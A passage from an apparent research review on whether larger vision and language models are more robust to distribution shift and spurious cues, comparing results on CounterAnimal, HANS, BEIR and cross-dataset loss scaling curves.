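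If bigG lost as much on the logit scale as ViT-B/16 did, its accuracy would fall from 87.6% on the easy set to 74.6% on the hard set, a drop of 13.0 points. Its actual drop is 10.6 points. Under this assumption, higher accuracy alone would account for about three quarters of the reduction in the drop from ViT-B/16 to bigG, leaving 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also had higher effective robustness, which is consistent with a small remaining benefit from size.

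Models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs allow a more direct comparison:

| Model and training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 |
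| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 |

The larger ViT-L/14 has no advantage over ViT-B/16 in either comparison, while ViT-H/14 is 2 to 3 points ahead of both. Four models with almost the same number of parameters and about 73% accuracy on the easy set differ by up to 8 points on the hard set. Patch size and data source therefore seem to matter at least as much as parameter count. ViT-B/32 may be at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues used that architecture to choose the photographs.

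That selection could also exaggerate the benefit of size, because a small CLIP model's mistakes are likely to resemble those of other small CLIP models. ImageNet-A exaggerates the effect of size in a similar way. To check for this, Wang and colleagues built a second version of their dataset around the mistakes of an ImageNet-trained model. On that version, the drop for the LAION-2B models was 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 and 12.4 for bigG, less than half the reduction on the original dataset. However, the reduction from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to its ViT-L/14 grew from 1.4 points on the original to about 3 on the second version. Selection therefore doesn't account for all of the benefit of larger models, but it makes the amount uncertain.

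The second version also changed how the two kinds of model compared. On the original dataset, ImageNet-trained classifiers had smaller drops than many CLIP models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points on the original dataset and 18.4 on the second version. Which kind of model appears more robust to misleading backgrounds therefore depends heavily on which model's mistakes were used to build the test.

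### Does more data help?

The studies also seem to disagree about data. Sarridis and colleagues call it the most reliable predictor of robustness, while Wang and colleagues found that adding more data did not necessarily shrink the drop.

The disagreement is smaller when the data come from one source. Moving from LAION's 400 million pairs to its 2 billion improved results slightly on both benchmarks. On CounterAnimal, the drop shrank by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. On UrbanCars, average worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.2%.

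Adding data made a much bigger difference when datasets were small. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection of image-text pairs that comes in several sizes. Models trained on 13 million of its pairs averaged 21.2% on UrbanCars. The average rose to 40.7% with 128 million pairs and 62.0% with about 1 billion, then fell slightly to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The architectures differ between these averages. The models trained on 13 million pairs also averaged only 3.8% on ImageNet, so the overall correlation of 0.41 may partly reflect models with so little training data that they do badly at everything.

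An older experiment on background cues had a similar result. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained image classifiers on datasets that differed in size by a factor of 16. More data raised accuracy, but the gap between accuracy on matching backgrounds and on random ones hardly changed.

Better data may help more than extra data, though the UrbanCars evidence is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues report a 25-point difference between models trained on the carefully filtered DFNDR-2B and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, and they attribute it to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B adds dataset reinforcement to the filtering used for DFN-2B, and models trained on DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%, about the same as those trained on LAION-2B. Models trained on CommonPool-1B and on its filtered counterpart, DataComp-1B, both averaged 62.0%. Filtering did improve ordinary recognition, with ImageNet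 accuracy of 77.3% for the DataComp-1B models and 54.0% for the CommonPool-1B models. On CounterAnimal, models trained on filtered data had smaller drops in accuracy than LAION-trained models of the same size, but they were also more accurate on the easy photographs.

### How many errors come from the background?

A photograph in CounterAnimal's hard set can be difficult for reasons other than its background. Flamingos in flight, for example, look different from flamingos standing in water. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to separate these causes. They divided each image into regions that a CLIP model represents similarly, blocked the model's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much this weakened the image's match with the class the model had predicted. If the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background, they attributed the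 error to the background.

Their ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven, or about 2.0 and 3.4 errors per 100 photographs. By this measure, the background directly explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. The method may miss some of the background's influence, since the background can change the result in a close case even when the model focuses on the animal.

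*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a compatible result by isolating the animal from its background. The drop stayed at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, two of the more robust models, so reliance on the background can't fully explain those drops.

To vary the background more cleanly, Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. The accuracy of three models trained on LAION-2B rose slightly with size on these images, from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 60.2% for ViT-H/14 and 61.6% for bigG. The share of errors driven by the background stayed about the same, at 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8%. Multiplying this share by each model's overall error rate gives 6.8, 6.5 and 6.8 background-driven errors per 100 images. The larger models therefore seem to have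 improved mainly by making fewer errors of other kinds.

The results were slightly more favorable to the larger model when the researchers shrank the objects, leaving more background in view. In that test, background-driven errors fell from 24.8 per 100 images for ViT-L/14 to 21.7 for bigG. These images are generated, so they are weaker evidence about natural shift than CounterAnimal is, but they make it doubtful that a smaller CounterAnimal drop mostly reflects less reliance on backgrounds.

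### The cue without the object

Another way to measure a model's reliance on a cue is to test it on images that contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They found 322 cues across 233 classes that could trigger a class by themselves, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird" or graffiti for "freight car". Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 such images, all real photographs, for each of 100 of these classes.

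The score is the probability that a classifier assigns the class higher confidence on a random photograph of the real object than on a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares model sizes within four families, with and without pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet.

| Family | Sizes | Standard ImageNet only | Pretrained on larger ImageNet |
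|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | B, L | 0.802, 0.803 | 0.892, 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | B, L, H | 0.848, 0.845, 0.867 | 0.907, 0.905, 0.919 |
| EfficientNetV2 | M, L | 0.846, 0.851 | 0.892, 0.893 |
| DeiT3 | S, L | 0.851, 0.863 | 0.845, 0.895 |

Larger models usually score slightly higher, but pretraining matters more in most rows. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-L's score by 0.107, while moving from B to L without pretraining added 0.001. The exception is DeiT3, whose small model gained nothing from pretraining. Outside these families, a ResNet-101 scored 0.748, well below the 0.851 of a smaller ResNet-50.

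The benefit of pretraining may come from the larger ImageNet's separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, which let a network learn that a bird feeder is not a hummingbird. Extra parameters don't provide this information. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs using the predictions of four classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B, so the scores of that model and closely related models may be too low.

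A model can score high and still fail badly, because the score compares confidence levels rather than final answers. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it applied that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting but no quill.

*From What to How* (2025) applies the same kind of score to CLIP models, using 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues along with newly discovered ones. Larger models consistently did better, but they were also better at telling the real object from unrelated ImageNet classes, so their advantage on the cues could come from better recognition in general.

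## Language models fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another

In most robustness studies of language models, researchers fine-tune several sizes of a pretrained model on the same labelled dataset, then test them on another dataset for the same task. In some studies, the test text comes from a different source, such as film reviews by the public instead of critics, which is a natural shift. In others, researchers write test examples on which a shallow rule that works in training gives the wrong answer.

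BERT base has 110 million parameters and BERT large has 340 million. Google pretrained both on 16 GB of text, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained on about 160 GB. Any difference between BERT large and RoBERTa large therefore probably comes from data or training recipe rather than size.

### Reviews, news and conversations

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) ran this comparison on seven datasets. Each table cell gives the in-distribution (ID) score, then the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The scores are percentages, except in the two similarity rows, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

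| Task | Trained on, then tested on | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Critics' snippets, public's full reviews | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| Sentiment | Public's full reviews, critics' snippets | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
| Reading comprehension | CNN, Daily Mail | 53.2, 46.7 | 67.2, 59.8 | 71.5, 72.2 |
| Sentence similarity | Headlines, news paraphrases | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
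| Sentence similarity | News paraphrases, headlines | 78.8, 73.0 | 81.6, 71.7 | 86.8, 83.9 |
| Entailment | Telephone calls, letters | 81.4, 82.3 | 84.0, 85.1 | 89.6, 90.0 |

BERT large loses at least as much as BERT base in the first five rows, and neither loses anything in the last. When the models are fine-tuned on reviews of restaurants with one cuisine and tested on another, the average drop over 12 pairs is 0.8 points for the base model and 0.9 for the large one. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger models do not shrink the robustness gap in language, although they do in computer vision.

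BERT large still has a higher OOD score than the base model in four of the six rows. In reading comprehension, for example, its ID score is 14.0 points higher and its OOD score 13.1 points higher, so the gap between ID and OOD changes by only 0.9 points. This looks more like movement along a trend than a failure to generalise, but Hendrycks and colleagues had too few models per dataset to fit a trend. In the sentence-similarity rows, however, the larger model does worse in absolute terms.

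RoBERTa usually loses less performance than BERT large when tested on a different dataset, which suggests that more pretraining data helps. Shrinking a model by distillation can make it less robust. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, lost 10.2 points when moved from CNN to Daily Mail articles, compared with 6.6 for BERT base.

### One trend for question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models, enough to fit a trend. The models had 11 million to 175 billion parameters and were tested on 16 datasets. The in-distribution (ID) dataset was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 included questions about Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots.

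Fully fine-tuned models of different sizes and architectures fell on roughly the same line, so their SQuAD scores largely predicted their average OOD scores. The researchers also found no strong correlation between parameter count and effective robustness within BERT or within GPT-2, where architecture and pretraining data are fixed.

Models with little or no fine-tuning were above the line, including zero-shot models and models that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, but about the same on the other datasets.

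Size might matter for models fine-tuned on only a few examples. Awadalla and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which both have over a billion parameters, were more robust than smaller models fine-tuned in the same way. But the comparison had no few-shot model of another architecture at that scale, such as a large T5, so either size or architecture could explain the result. The advantage also shrank as the GPT models trained on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to remove much of it, whatever its cause.

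Some individual shifts differ from the average. On DROP, whose questions require steps such as arithmetic, scores rise quickly only once a model passes about 70 on SQuAD. If the larger models in a family pass that score, the family could seem to become robust at a certain size, as happens on ImageNet-A.

### Equal accuracy from fewer examples

Another way to separate the effect of size from that of accuracy is to give larger models less fine-tuning data, until their ID accuracy matches that of smaller ones. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 to 24 layers, on subsets of the training data. They tuned the settings separately for each subset and interpolated between the results to compare OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

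Larger models needed fewer examples on every task, but they were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. In question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the curves for different sizes were nearly the same. The question-answering result matches the trend Awadalla and colleagues found.

Even in sentiment analysis, larger models were less robust on one shift, from the critics' snippets in SST-2 to full IMDb reviews. Their accuracy improved on the snippets but not on the reviews. Liu and colleagues think this is because the SST-2 examples are single sentences while the IMDb reviews are paragraphs, and extra parameters don't help a model handle longer text. The table above shows a milder version of this pattern, with BERT large gaining 1.7 points on the snippets but only 0.8 on the reviews.

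In this design, a larger model that matches a smaller one's ID accuracy has seen fewer labelled examples, so it has had less chance to learn patterns peculiar to that dataset. The benefit in sentiment analysis could therefore come from the extra parameters or from the lighter fine-tuning. This makes the null results more convincing, because larger models gained nothing there even with both possible advantages.

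### When word overlap misleads

In MultiNLI, the standard dataset for natural language inference, sentence pairs that share most of their words are usually entailments, meaning the second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore do well by predicting entailment whenever the sentences share most of their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test on which that rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Half of the 30,000 HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always follows the rule scores 50%. The pairs come from templates, so HANS is not a natural shift.

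In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned BERT models of six sizes on MultiNLI, using both a popular library's training code and their own. The table also includes ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same parameters in several layers. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Library code: MultiNLI, HANS | Own code: MultiNLI, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
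| BERT tiny | 4.4 | 64.5, 50.0 | 67.4, 50.0 |
| BERT mini | 11.3 | 72.3, 51.0 | 76.3, 52.3 |
| BERT small | 29.1 | 76.5, 50.4 | 78.4, 51.1 |
| BERT medium | 41.7 | 79.6, 51.0 | 80.0, 52.0 |
| BERT base | 110 | 83.7, 54.0 | 84.0, 69.0 |
| BERT large | 340 | 85.9, 72.0 | 86.5, 77.8 |
| ALBERT base | 11 | 83.1, 66.6 | 84.2, 69.2 |

With the library code, a tenfold increase in parameters, from BERT tiny to BERT medium, raises MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points but leaves HANS accuracy near 50%. HANS accuracy jumps only in BERT models larger than medium. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the jump, since ALBERT base has fewer parameters than BERT small and does far better. With the researchers' own code, ALBERT base and BERT base have almost the same accuracy on both tests, despite a tenfold difference in parameters. HANS accuracy may therefore depend more on how well a model has learned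 the MultiNLI task than on its parameter count.

The training code affects robustness about as much as model size does. Switching code raised BERT base from 54% to 69% on HANS, while its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed. Bhargava and colleagues report that published HANS scores for this model range from 50.0% to 62.5%. An estimate of the effect of size based on a single training recipe could easily be too high or too low.

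### A few hundred counterexamples

MultiNLI also contains a few pairs that break the overlap rule, and Tu and colleagues tested how much pretrained models depend on them. Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 are non-entailments in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. When the researchers removed non-entailments with high overlap, HANS accuracy fell sharply. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did little harm. RoBERTa large, the biggest model with the most pretraining data, did slightly better than the others but also depended on the counterexamples.

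Tu and colleagues also compared sizes on PAWS, a test built from questions on the website Quora. Its creators swapped words to make pairs of questions with the same vocabulary but different meanings. For example, one question asks whether all dogs are smart and some are dumb, and the other asks whether all are dumb and some are smart. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

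| Model | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 62.5 (3.4) | 36.1 (0.8) |
| BERT large | 71.4 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.8) |
| RoBERTa base | 74.1 (0.9) | 42.6 (1.9) |
| RoBERTa large | 77.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (4.8) |

Larger models do better on HANS, as larger BERT models did on the rare groups in MultiNLI, but RoBERTa base beats the much larger BERT large. On PAWS, every model does worse than guessing, and size makes no consistent difference. The Quora training set has only 247 counterexamples, and the pattern PAWS tests is also harder to learn than the one in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, the models soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples.

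Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Someone who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may underestimate how robust the model could become.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in much larger models. The researchers took seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained by Meta on the same data, and fine-tuned each on 16 examples. When they kept the version of each model with the best in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by HANS accuracy instead, smaller models did well too. On RTE, another entailment dataset, choosing by HANS accuracy led seven of ten runs with 2.7 billion parameters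 to do at least as well on HANS as on in-distribution data.

Some of the apparent benefit of size therefore comes from choosing when to stop fine-tuning. This choice doesn't require much OOD data, since 50 examples were enough to tell good versions of a 13-billion-parameter model from bad ones. OOD accuracy also didn't always rise with size. Among models trained on RTE, with versions chosen by ID accuracy, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged about 14 points more on HANS than the smallest, but the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 9 points more. Mosbach and colleagues found no clear relation between size and accuracy in models trained on Quora questions.

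### Examples that larger models get wrong

A larger model can have higher average accuracy and still do worse on some individual examples, just as it can on rare groups. Such examples are hard to find because predictions change from one training run to the next. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), one BERT large model was worse than one BERT base model on 4.5% of the MultiNLI examples, but two BERT base models that differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning disagreed on about 8%.

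To deal with this, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times. For every example, they calculated d, how often the large models were right minus how often the small ones were. They measured the share of examples with d below a negative threshold t.

Chance alone would put some examples below t, so they needed a baseline. They split the models into two mixed groups, each with five large and five small ones, and calculated the difference between the groups in the same way. Any such difference must be noise. If a large model is truly at least as good on an example, the mixed comparison is at least as likely to fall below t as the real one. It follows that, on average over random seeds,

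share where the large model is truly worse ≥ share with d ≤ t − share below t in the mixed comparison.

For BERT large and BERT mini, with t = −0.4, the two shares on the right are 4.22% and 0.35%. The large model is therefore worse on at least about 4% of examples, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. This lower bound was between 1% and 4% across MultiNLI, a sentiment dataset and the Quora questions.

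Bad labels explain only part of this. One of the researchers checked the labels of examples that the small model nearly always got right and the large one nearly always got wrong, along with other examples, without knowing which were which. On MultiNLI, the labels were clearly correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the second. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labelled examples from the first group, so it is hard to predict which natural shifts would contain more of them. The test examples also came from the same distribution as the training data.

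Larger models were also less consistent between fine-tuning runs. The variance due to fine-tuning, averaged over examples, rose from 0.036 for BERT mini to 0.043 for BERT large, while the variance due to pretraining fell from 0.017 to 0.007. Comparing one run per size is therefore especially unreliable for individual examples or small groups.

### Searching unfamiliar documents

Natural shifts occur in search when people use a system on a new kind of document. In dense retrieval, a language model turns each query and document into a vector, and the system ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT models with 0.5 million to 82 million parameters on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches. They then tested the models on BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets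 from fields such as biomedicine and finance.

They fitted the loss on each test with a curve of the form

L(N) = (M/N)^μ + δ,

where N is the number of parameters, δ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and M and μ are constants. OOD loss fell smoothly as models grew, but more slowly than the loss on MS MARCO. Adding training data had the opposite pattern and helped more on the unfamiliar datasets.

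Their joint curve for size and data allows a rough comparison of how each affects ID performance and robustness, although the robustness score also includes adversarial attacks. The curve implies that, with unlimited training data, increasing the model from 0.5 million to 82 million parameters would cut the removable part of the loss from 0.36 to 0.05 on MS MARCO, but only from 0.58 to 0.35 on the robustness tests. With unlimited model size, increasing the training data from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs would cut the loss by 0.05 on MS MARCO and 0.15 on the robustness tests. If that holds more widely, a smaller model trained on more data could be more robust than a larger model with the same ID performance.

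Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues (2022), in *No Parameter Left Behind*, also trained on MS MARCO and tested on BEIR, but found nearly the reverse with rerankers, which read the query and a document together instead of comparing two vectors. Higher scores are better. The two columns use different ranking measures, so only changes within a column are easy to interpret.

| Model | Type | Parameters | MS MARCO | BEIR average |
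|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | Reranker | 60 million | 0.357 | 0.426 |
| monoT5 | Reranker | 220 million | 0.381 | 0.478 |
| monoT5 | Reranker | 3 billion | 0.398 | 0.532 |
| MiniLM | Distilled reranker | 22 million | 0.390 | 0.489 |
| GTR | Dense retriever | 4.8 billion | 0.388 | 0.458 |

Enlarging monoT5 from 220 million to 3 billion parameters barely improves its score on MS MARCO, the dataset used for fine-tuning, but improves it on all 18 BEIR datasets. MiniLM and the largest monoT5 have similar scores on MS MARCO but differ much more on BEIR. This is some of the better evidence that larger models can be more robust after fine-tuning, though MiniLM was also trained differently.

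Architecture may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021), which introduced GTR, found that larger dense retrievers consistently did better on unfamiliar datasets, even with vectors of a fixed length. But Rosa and colleagues note that GTR improves more slowly with size than monoT5, although both are built on T5. They suspect that the fixed vector length limits how much extra parameters help. The largest BERT model in the 2025 study was also far smaller than the 3-billion-parameter reranker, so Liu, de Rijke and colleagues could not have seen a benefit that appears only in models with billions of parameters.

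### Fine-tuning newer models

Recent fine-tuning studies that vary size within one model family are fairly small, and few test natural shifts. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted cues, such as a date in every correct answer. The cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust overall, but the researchers call this inconclusive, and smaller models sometimes did slightly better at following instructions. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 retrievers were generally more robust to reworded queries and planted documents, both synthetic changes.

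*GLARE* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to turn plain-language questions into database queries. Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters had almost the same ID accuracy, 95.4% and 95.2%, so their OOD accuracy can be compared directly. It was 30.3% for the smaller model and 34.3% for the larger. A 9-billion-parameter version reached 35.0%, so size helped a little up to 9 billion parameters and not at all beyond that. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached 40.0%, so the choice of pretrained model mattered more than a thirteenfold difference in size.

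## Scaling curves that compare loss on familiar and unfamiliar data

Results from fine-tuned language models depend heavily on the training settings and on when training stops. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models right after pretraining on next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining. They measure loss, in nats, instead of accuracy. The loss at each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a dataset. At a loss of 3 nats, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 5%, and each further 0.1 nats lowers that probability by about a tenth.

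Loss usually changes smoothly as models grow, even on tests where accuracy stays at chance, so researchers can fit curves to it.

### A nearly constant penalty

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured the loss on held-out WebText2 pages and on text from Wikipedia, two collections of books and a general sample of the web. These are natural shifts because nobody altered the text to create them.

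On WebText2, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the tables that represent the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. Loss on the other sources fell in parallel. In the researchers' summary, a model pays a roughly constant penalty on text from a different distribution, and apart from that it improves there about as much as it does on its training distribution.

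They also checked whether anything besides WebText2 loss affected loss on other text. A large model partway through training had about the same loss on other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, depth made no difference either. So the extra parameters lowered loss on unfamiliar text, but apparently only as much as any other way of reaching the same WebText2 loss would have.

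It is less clear how the penalty changes as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues describe it both as roughly constant and as growing very slowly, but they report nearly identical exponents for all the datasets, which would make it shrink. By their formula, going from 1 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowers WebText2 loss from 4.0 to 2.3 nats. If the small model's loss were 10% higher on Wikipedia than on WebText2, the penalty would be 0.40 nats. With identical exponents, the large model's loss would also be 10% higher on Wikipedia, so the penalty would fall to 0.23 nats. With a constant penalty, its loss would be about 17% higher. All three descriptions can be roughly right over a limited range of sizes, but they lead to different predictions for much larger models.

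### The curve that links two losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, replaced the constant penalty with a more flexible curve. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets, one of which was entirely computer code. For a single model tested on two datasets, x and y, they propose

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

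- L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two datasets. Here x is the familiar one.
- E_x and E_y are floors: the losses that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited training data from the same source.
- K sets how much loss above the floor on y goes with a given amount above the floor on x.
- κ (kappa) sets how the curve bends. With κ = 1 it is a straight line.

Because E_y is the floor for a model that never trains on y, it can be well above the floor for a model that does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found large differences of this kind, even between some datasets that seemed similar. If their curves hold, making a model larger could not fully make up for the missing data.

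An invented example shows how a larger model moves along the curve. Let E_x = 2, E_y = 2.5 and K = 1.2.

| Model | Familiar loss | Unfamiliar loss, κ = 0.8 | Unfamiliar loss, κ = 1 | Unfamiliar loss, κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Large | 2.5 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Very large | 2.1 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.58 |

With κ = 1, the difference between the two losses shrinks from 0.70 nats for the small model to 0.52 for the very large one, but all three models lie on the curve. If someone trained the small model on more text until its familiar loss reached 2.5, its unfamiliar loss would be 3.10, the same as the large model's. The large model would have the equivalent of effective robustness only if its unfamiliar loss were below 3.10.

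When κ is below 1, each nat of reduction in loss on familiar data lowers the loss on unfamiliar data by a larger amount as the model improves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found this pattern when they measured loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice tests. They suspect that such questions resemble a rare part of the pretraining text, which a model learns only if it is large or has trained for a long time. They found κ above 1 when they compared loss on English web text with loss on code, so further improvement on English eventually led to little improvement on code.

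The curve also constrains how model size affects unfamiliar loss. Suppose that excess familiar loss shrinks in proportion to N^−α as the number of parameters N grows, and in proportion to D^−β as the number of training tokens D grows. Excess unfamiliar loss must then shrink with exponents κα and κβ. Size and data can each have a large effect, but the ratio of the unfamiliar exponent to the familiar one must be κ for both. If the ratio for size differs from the ratio for data, a larger model and a model trained on more data can have the same familiar loss but different unfamiliar losses.

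The fitted curves predicted losses well for models trained with 20 times as much computation, but they depend on the floors, which are hard to estimate. Fits across datasets were also noisier at high losses. The study was designed to predict losses across datasets, so it didn't isolate the effect of model size.

### Changing one factor at a time

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues ran that test in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They collected over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and fitted curves of the same form to between 200 and 800 of them for each configuration. Then they changed one factor and trained again from scratch. If the new checkpoints fell on the old curve, the factor had only moved models along it, but if they formed a new curve, the factor had changed the relationship between loss on familiar data and loss on unfamiliar data.

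They trained models with two very different architectures. Llama, a transformer, compares each token with earlier ones, while Mamba reads text in order and updates a running summary. They trained each model on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (general web text) or The Pile (a mixture of sources). They then tested the models on nine sets of questions on subjects such as common sense and school science.

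To measure how far a change moved the curve, they calculated the area between the old curve and the new one:

| Factor changed | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model reads at once | 0.02 |
| Tokeniser (how the text is split into tokens) | 0.01 |

The areas cover a loss range of 2 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. So changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average, and changing the model's size moved it by about 0.01.

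For the size comparison, they combined three widths with three depths in each architecture. The models range from 59 million to 420 million parameters, but vocabulary tables account for much of that count. Kaplan and colleagues estimate a transformer's remaining parameters as about 12 × layers × width². By that formula, the Llama models range from about 3 million to 151 million, a 48-fold difference. Models across this range followed the same curve.

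Increasing model size did lower test loss. For Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu, going from 8 to 12 layers lowered average loss from 3.67 to 3.58 on five collections of ordinary text, and from 4.36 to 4.04 on five of the question sets.

Two Llama models of the same size, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, show the effect of data most clearly. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on the ordinary text, but on the questions the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, where the losses were 2.24 and 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on two of the other tests, so neither dataset was better on every test. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern among the caption sources they compared for CLIP.

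This is the most direct evidence that size leaves the relation between familiar and unfamiliar loss unchanged, and it agrees with the single trend that Awadalla and colleagues found for fine-tuned question answering. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared sizes using only their own models, which were much smaller than the largest released models in the study, at 20 billion parameters. They think an effect at larger sizes is unlikely but don't rule it out. Many of the 6,000 checkpoints also come from the same training runs, so they aren't all independent evidence.

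The tests are also poor examples of natural shift. The researchers had no pairs of datasets like ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so they compared ordinary text with question sets that differ from it in format, subject and difficulty all at once.

### Rare text in an average loss

Average loss, like average accuracy, can hide a failure on rare data. If a dialect makes up 1% of the tokens and the loss on it rises by a full nat, the average rises by only 0.01, even though the model now typically gives the right token in that dialect 37% of its earlier probability. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so nobody would notice the change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that two models with the same average loss can spread it across tokens very differently, which could reflect different abilities.

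Measuring groups separately avoids this problem. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, compared two sets of tweets, one aligned with African American English and the other with the English of white Americans. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was higher on the first set at every model size. It fell at roughly the same rate on both, so the gap did not close. If two perplexities fall by the same percentage, the difference between their losses stays constant, much like the penalty that Kaplan and colleagues described, but here the penalty affects a particular group of people.

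*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tracked gaps in loss between groups of test data across 255 language models. Gaps between academic subjects tended to close with scale, while gaps between regional dialects of English changed differently depending on the region's population. Scale here means computation, which increases with both model size and the amount of training, so the study can't show which of the two closed the gaps.

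### Separate exponents for size and data

If gains from a larger model and gains from more data carry over to unfamiliar data differently, a single curve would hide the difference. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) fits size and data together, but for a different kind of transfer, which is how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace.

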